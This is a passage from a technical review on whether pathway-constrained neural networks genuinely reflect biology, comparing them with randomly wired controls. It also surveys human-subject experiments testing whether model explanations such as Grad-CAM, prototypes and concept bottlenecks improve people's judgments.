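| P-NET | Primary or metastatic prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PathCNN | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.745 | 0.746 |
| DeepKEGG | Return of a cancer | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | Sensitivity to drugs | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Survival time | Concordance | 0.632 | 0.645 |

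The random version was significantly better for DeepKEGG, PathDNN and MPVNN, and the other 12 models showed no significant difference. For five models, Caranzano and colleagues also drew 30 sets of random connections, which confirmed that the first set hadn't performed unusually well by chance. Removing the most predictive genes from the data didn't reveal an advantage for real pathways either.

The evidence that real pathways gave no clear advantage is stronger than the evidence that random ones were sometimes better. Any two of the 20 training sets share about 80% of their samples, so the results aren't independent, and ordinary significance tests overstate the evidence. When Allemailem and colleagues corrected for such an overlap in one of their own comparisons, the p-value rose from 0.018 to 0.16. The effect of random connections on MPVNN also differed greatly between cancers, which the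 average doesn't show. They raised its score from 0.651 to 0.746 for colorectal cancer but lowered it from 0.710 to 0.598 for liver cancer.

Caranzano and colleagues then compared the gene rankings from networks with real and random pathways. DeepKEGG's 100 highest-ranked features included 21 known tumour genes when the network used real pathways and 20 when it used random ones. Known Alzheimer's genes stood out in both versions of PINNet. The correlation between the two versions' rankings was 0.56 for BINN, a classifier that uses protein data, and 0.4 for PASNet, which predicts survival.

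These comparisons need reference values. If a fifth of all the features in the data were known tumour genes, a random ranking would also have about 20 in its top 100. Known cancer genes also tend to be well studied and well connected, so a ranking that favours connected genes will find many of them. Allemailem and colleagues avoid this by comparing their top genes with random sets of equally connected genes. The natural reference for the correlations is the correlation between two replicates of the real network. Changing PASNet's pathways made a large difference to its ranking if replicates correlate at 0.9, but no difference if they correlate at 0.4 or less.

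### What random wiring can't test

Each input still represents the same gene when the connections change, so one can compare the gene rankings of a real and a random network. But a pathway unit with 50 random genes doesn't represent any pathway, so its score has no counterpart in the real network. Caranzano and colleagues therefore left PathCNN, whose explanations identify whole pathways, out of the comparison of rankings.

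The experiment therefore shows that these models can predict well, and can probably find many of the same genes, without real pathways. It doesn't test whether a unit labelled "DNA repair" in the real network follows the activity of DNA repair in the cell. But if a network whose units have the wrong genes is just as accurate, accuracy is no evidence that the units work as labelled.

Stability might provide better evidence. In *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a new version of P-NET was about as accurate as a random network with the same number of connections, but its pathway scores varied less from run to run. They interpret this as a sign that the connections represent real biology. There are two other possible explanations. If each run of the random network draws new connections, a unit receives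 different genes every time, so its score changes. Real pathways also differ greatly in size and position, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny got reproducible scores from these differences alone when they shuffled the labels. Repeating the stability comparison on shuffled labels would show how much of P-NET's advantage comes from the disease data.

### Studies in which real pathways did better

Pedersen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about P-NET's accuracy. They trained 30 copies with the real connections and 30 with randomly permuted ones, and the random networks had a significantly lower area under the precision–recall curve. But they used only one split of the patients, with 102 in the test set. Training 30 copies shows that the starting weights didn't cause the gap, but not that the gap would appear with other patients. Caranzano and colleagues varied the split and found no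 significant difference, so their result is a better guide to accuracy on new patients. The real connections could still help slightly, because P-NET's AUC varied by about 0.02 between their splits and a gain of less than 0.01 could easily go unnoticed.

One would expect prior knowledge to help most when there are few samples, and P-NET's advantage over a dense network in the original study was clearest in that case. But the two networks differed in the number of connections per node as well as in what the connections represented, so any sparse wiring might have performed equally well. Most of the datasets that Caranzano and colleagues used had fewer than 1,300 samples, and random connections matched real ones on those datasets too.

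In other studies, the result depended on the measure or the type of model. *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline* presents a network that predicts scores on cognitive tests. Shuffling its connections raised the mean squared error for most tests, but some of the shuffled networks had a slightly lower mean absolute error than the original on three of the four tests. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the real connections may mainly have prevented a few large errors.

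Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, studied a model of signalling inside cells, which isn't a classifier. They added 100 random connections to each of 50 copies of the model, rather than replacing the real ones. Training shrank the added connections more than the real ones if the penalty on large weights was strong enough. This suggests that the data favoured the known connections in that model. Nordenstorm and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting such a model.

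The method of randomising connections also matters. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), a study of networks wired like real brain circuits, warns that random controls can create apparent effects of wiring if they don't preserve each node's number of connections. Caranzano and colleagues kept the number of genes in each pathway but not the number of pathways for each gene, so well-connected genes such as TP53 lost their extra routes to the output. If a real network beats such a control, the extra routes may be the reason, rather than the grouping of genes into pathways. A stricter control swaps connections in pairs. If gene A belongs to pathway P and gene B to pathway Q, the swap puts A in Q and B in P, so every gene and pathway keeps its number of connections.

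Many developers of networks with built-in biological knowledge make no comparison that could isolate the effect of real pathways. Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, reviewed 86 papers on such networks. Of these, 54 compared the network with a neural network lacking biological knowledge, 56 with other kinds of model, and 22 with another biologically informed design. Even the 54 don't all isolate the effect of real pathways, because a dense network also differs in sparsity. Selby and colleagues conclude that no study has conclusively shown that the activity of the named units reflects both the data and the built-in knowledge.

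### A procedure for checking node importance

The studies support the following checks before anyone interprets the node scores of such a network:

1. Measure accuracy on new cases, and don't rank nodes if it is close to chance. If only the gene ranking matters, train a random forest as well. Glettig and colleagues found that random forests and support vector machines chose more consistent sets of top genes than any of their neural networks.
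2. Train about 50 replicates and report the average and spread of each node's score. Vary the division of the data as well as the starting weights.
3. Train the same number of networks on shuffled labels, and report the corrected scores beside the raw ones. Equally informative inputs can then show how much of the background comes from wiring alone.
4. Compare the network with several random versions in which every gene and pathway keeps its number of connections. Cai, Poulos and colleagues (2024), in *DeePathNet*, planned for ten random versions of their cancer model. Use the same divisions of the data for all versions, and a significance test that allows for overlapping training sets.
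5. Plant a signal in the genes of one pathway and check whether that pathway's unit rises in the ranking. This extends the single-gene test of Miller and colleagues to the pathway units, whose names the other checks don't test directly. Pathways that share many of the same genes will probably rise too.

The computation required depends on the model. Esser-Skala and Fortelny used an ordinary laptop to train 153 copies of P-NET for their main experiments, while some of the larger models that Caranzano and colleagues tested needed several days of continuous computation.

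## Experiments with people who use the explanations

A correct explanation can be useless to the person who reads it. BagNet's heat maps show the exact evidence for each class, but if two bird species have average scores of 5.1 and 5.0 over hundreds of patches, their maps look almost the same, and a user can't tell from the colours which species the network chose. A clear map may also persuade someone to accept a wrong prediction. Conversely, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that post hoc explanations can make clinicians more accurate even if they don't reproduce the system's reasoning.

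Experiments with people measure different kinds of usefulness:

- Predicting the output. Participants say what the classifier will predict. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people studied examples with explanations and then predicted the classifier's answers in short tests. Uninformative explanations made them worse at this.
- Spotting errors. Participants judge whether a prediction is right. Someone who accepts everything accepts all the correct predictions but rejects none of the wrong ones. Averaging the two rates gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin.
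- Making a decision. Participants do the task themselves with the classifier's help. Some of them should see the prediction without an explanation, because the prediction alone may account for the whole improvement.

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. If a map shows clearly why a network mistook a tern for a gull, the user may predict the network's answer but also believe it, even though it is wrong. An explanation also has to add something the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses earlier experiments and finds that when participants judged the sentiment of texts, explanations added almost nothing to what they could work out alone. A pilot test without explanations could have shown in advance that they wouldn't help.

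### Grad-CAM and three constrained networks

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, made an early direct comparison between a post hoc method and constrained networks. They ran 19 studies with 950 online participants, 50 per study. Participants saw explanations from Grad-CAM on an ordinary network, from BagNet, or from the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Most of the studies used the CUB bird photographs, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

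In the agreement task, participants saw the explanation for one prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four classes and chose the class they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also chose the class they thought the network had predicted. The table shows the results for birds. Guessing would score 25% in the last four rows.

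| What participants did | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the true class when the network was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Chose the true class when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
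| Chose the network's class when it was right | 69.2% | 50.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chose the network's class when it was wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. BagNet and ProtoPNet users distinguished correct from wrong predictions better than Grad-CAM users, except on ImageNet. There, Grad-CAM users did better, accepting 70.8% of correct and 55.2% of wrong predictions, while BagNet users accepted 66.0% of correct and 64.4% of wrong ones.

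The BagNet results show most clearly how an exact explanation can fail. To find the network's prediction, participants only had to pick the map with the most red and the least blue. When the network was wrong, they managed this 30.0% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Grad-CAM users found the predicted class more often, which also explains their high score for choosing the true class, although knowing the prediction helped only when the network was right.

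Kim and colleagues describe the high acceptance of wrong predictions as confirmation bias. But every participant saw an explanation, because a group without one would have had no basis for judging the predictions once the names were hidden. The study therefore shows that explanations didn't stop people from trusting wrong predictions, but it doesn't show that they caused the trust.

Prototype networks raised another difficulty, because their similarity scores did not match people's judgments. The correlation between participants' ratings and ProtoTree's scores was 0.06. Participants did understand decision trees, answering 86.5% of the questions about a simple example correctly.

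*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the prototypes' activation values and sorts the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these networks reach a decision. It also argues that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations in HIVE because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot tests. For example, ProtoTree's tree had 511 decision nodes, but participants made only the last two decisions. The low scores therefore apply to simplified explanations, although full versions that overwhelm people would hardly be more useful.

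Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a network without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. Preferences are thus a poor substitute for measuring performance. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians preferred a combined explanation to a single-method one in 30 of 42 responses, but this doesn't show that the combined explanation would improve their decisions.

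Automatic measures are no substitute for experiments with people. Kim and colleagues scored how well each Grad-CAM map located the object in the image, and found that these scores had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the prediction.

### Does a more faithful explanation help people more?

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) repeated HIVE's two tasks with newer networks in a pilot study of 33 people. Their network, IsoPartFormer, divides a bird into six parts and processes each separately, so that a part's score can't depend on the rest of the image. It adds up the scores for parts and for pairs of parts. They compared it with Grad-CAM and two other constrained networks: ProtoViT, which uses prototypes, and PDiscoFormer, which finds parts but lets information pass between them.

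The second column of the table shows how well the scores for parts predicted the effect of removing those parts from the image, measured by rank correlation (1 is perfect). The last column averages the rates of accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones.

| Explanation | Predicts effect of removal | People chose the true class | People chose the network's class | People judged one prediction correctly |
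|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Not listed | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 0.11 | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 0.34 | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.94 | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |

IsoPartFormer's scores were far more faithful than ProtoViT's, but people judging a single prediction chose the true class only slightly more often with IsoPartFormer than with ProtoViT (p = 0.65) or Grad-CAM (p = 0.81). Neither difference was significant. People did significantly better with IsoPartFormer than with PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02).

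Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that faithful explanations make a model's decisions easier to anticipate. The results in the fourth column fit this, but they report no significance test for it, and PDiscoFormer did worse than ProtoViT despite its more faithful scores. Each figure is based on only 99 answers. The four explanations also differed in appearance as well as faithfulness. IsoPartFormer's gave percentages and a matching training image, while Grad-CAM's was only a heat map.

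Grad-CAM users did best at judging single predictions in this pilot, but those in HIVE averaged only 52.6% on the same task with the same bird dataset. The networks, images and participants all differed, so a result from one such experiment may not carry over to another.

### When concept explanations improved decisions

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether concept explanations improve people's decisions. In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items and was randomly assigned one of four levels of support. The concept bottleneck model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and was right on eight of the ten items.

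| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

In the sparrow experiment, people did significantly better with either kind of concept support than with no support, but not with the label alone. The overall difference between concepts and the label alone wasn't significant in either experiment. Concepts helped most clearly when the model misclassified an email. In those cases, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). The concepts probably gave them a reason to doubt the prediction.

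Participants who could edit the concepts mostly changed ones that were wrong. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. About a third of them never changed anything. Excluding these people raised the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049). But the comparison is then no longer fully randomized, since people who edit concepts may also look at the birds more carefully. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because looking carefully may help more with a striped chest than with the tone of an email.

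CUB's labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so an ordinary concept model trained on CUB would often show users concepts that aren't visible in the photograph. Bogani and colleagues also avoided this problem in the sparrow experiment by choosing photographs in which all six features were visible and checking the labels by hand.

*Show and Tell* (2025) compares a concept model with post hoc naming, in which a program looks for names that fit the units of an ordinary ResNet-50. For each unit, 25 people looked at the five images that activated it most. They rated the concept model's units higher, both on whether the images had something in common and on whether the name described it. This supports training units to match concepts, but five images can't show how a unit responds to other images, and participants didn't use the explanations to make decisions.

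### Adding a post hoc map to concept explanations

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested a constrained network combined with a post hoc method. They gave some users of a concept bottleneck model an attribution map for each concept.

Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin conditions. All of them saw the predicted concepts and could change them, and half also saw the maps. Accuracy was 75.0% without maps and 81.7% with them, but this difference of four answers out of 60 was not significant (one-sided p = 0.09). The clinicians with maps changed concepts 11 times and the others 82 times, so the maps may have provided information that the others looked for by editing concepts. Because every clinician saw the concepts, the study can't show whether the concepts helped.

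The same researchers had 104 lay people play blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Those who saw concepts played more accurately than those who saw only the suggestion (p = 0.042, again in a one-sided test). Letting people edit the concepts gave no significant further benefit.

### Clinicians and a prototype network

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The clinicians first worked on their own. At least a day later, they repeated the task with estimates from a network based on ProtoPNet. After another break, they repeated it with the network's prototypes and heat maps as well as its estimates.

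The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the network's estimates, and to 14.3 with the explanations. The second drop wasn't statistically significant. Nicolson and colleagues used a test for separate groups, although the same people took part throughout. A paired test on the changes they list for each clinician still gives a p-value of about 0.35. The explanations always came last, so practice could also account for some of the small improvement.

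The effect of the explanations varied widely between clinicians. Three improved by 6 to 7 days when they saw the explanations, while four got worse, two of them by more than 4 days. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit. Confidence rose slightly, but trust in the network did not. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better to copy its estimates, but the explanations didn't make them rely on it significantly more.

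Some clinicians found the highlighted regions confusing or unrelated to the image. They may have had good reason, because Xu-Darme and colleagues showed that ProtoPNet's usual display can highlight the wrong part of an image.

### Experts, unfamiliar tasks and long-term use

Most participants in these experiments weren't experts in the task. Hiding the species names in HIVE made the test fairer for lay people but removed information an ornithologist would use to check an explanation. Even the sonographers tested by Nicolson and colleagues had an unfamiliar task, since they normally estimate age by measuring the head, not by looking at the image. None of the sonographers had used heat maps for image analysis before. People who are unsure of their own answer may rely more on a network and are less able to notice when its reasons are wrong.

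*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) found only one experiment, on fetal age, in which clinicians used explanations from prototype networks for medical imaging.

Long-term effects are harder to judge from sessions this short. HIVE's studies took about 7 to 14 minutes on average, and Bogani and colleagues never told participants whether their answers were right. A clinician who used a network for months and saw how patients fared might learn which concepts it often gets wrong, or might stop reading the explanations. In blackjack, participants changed correctly predicted concepts less often as they played more games, but kept correcting wrong ones at about the same rate. This suggests that people can get better at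 telling which concepts need correcting, at least over 14 games.

The comparisons between post hoc methods and constrained networks also changed both the network and the explanation. A cleaner experiment would use one constrained network and randomly assign people to see its predictions alone, with its built-in scores, or with a Grad-CAM map. If that network were a B-cos network or an additive model, neither of which these experiments tested on people, the results could show whether users benefit from exact scores.
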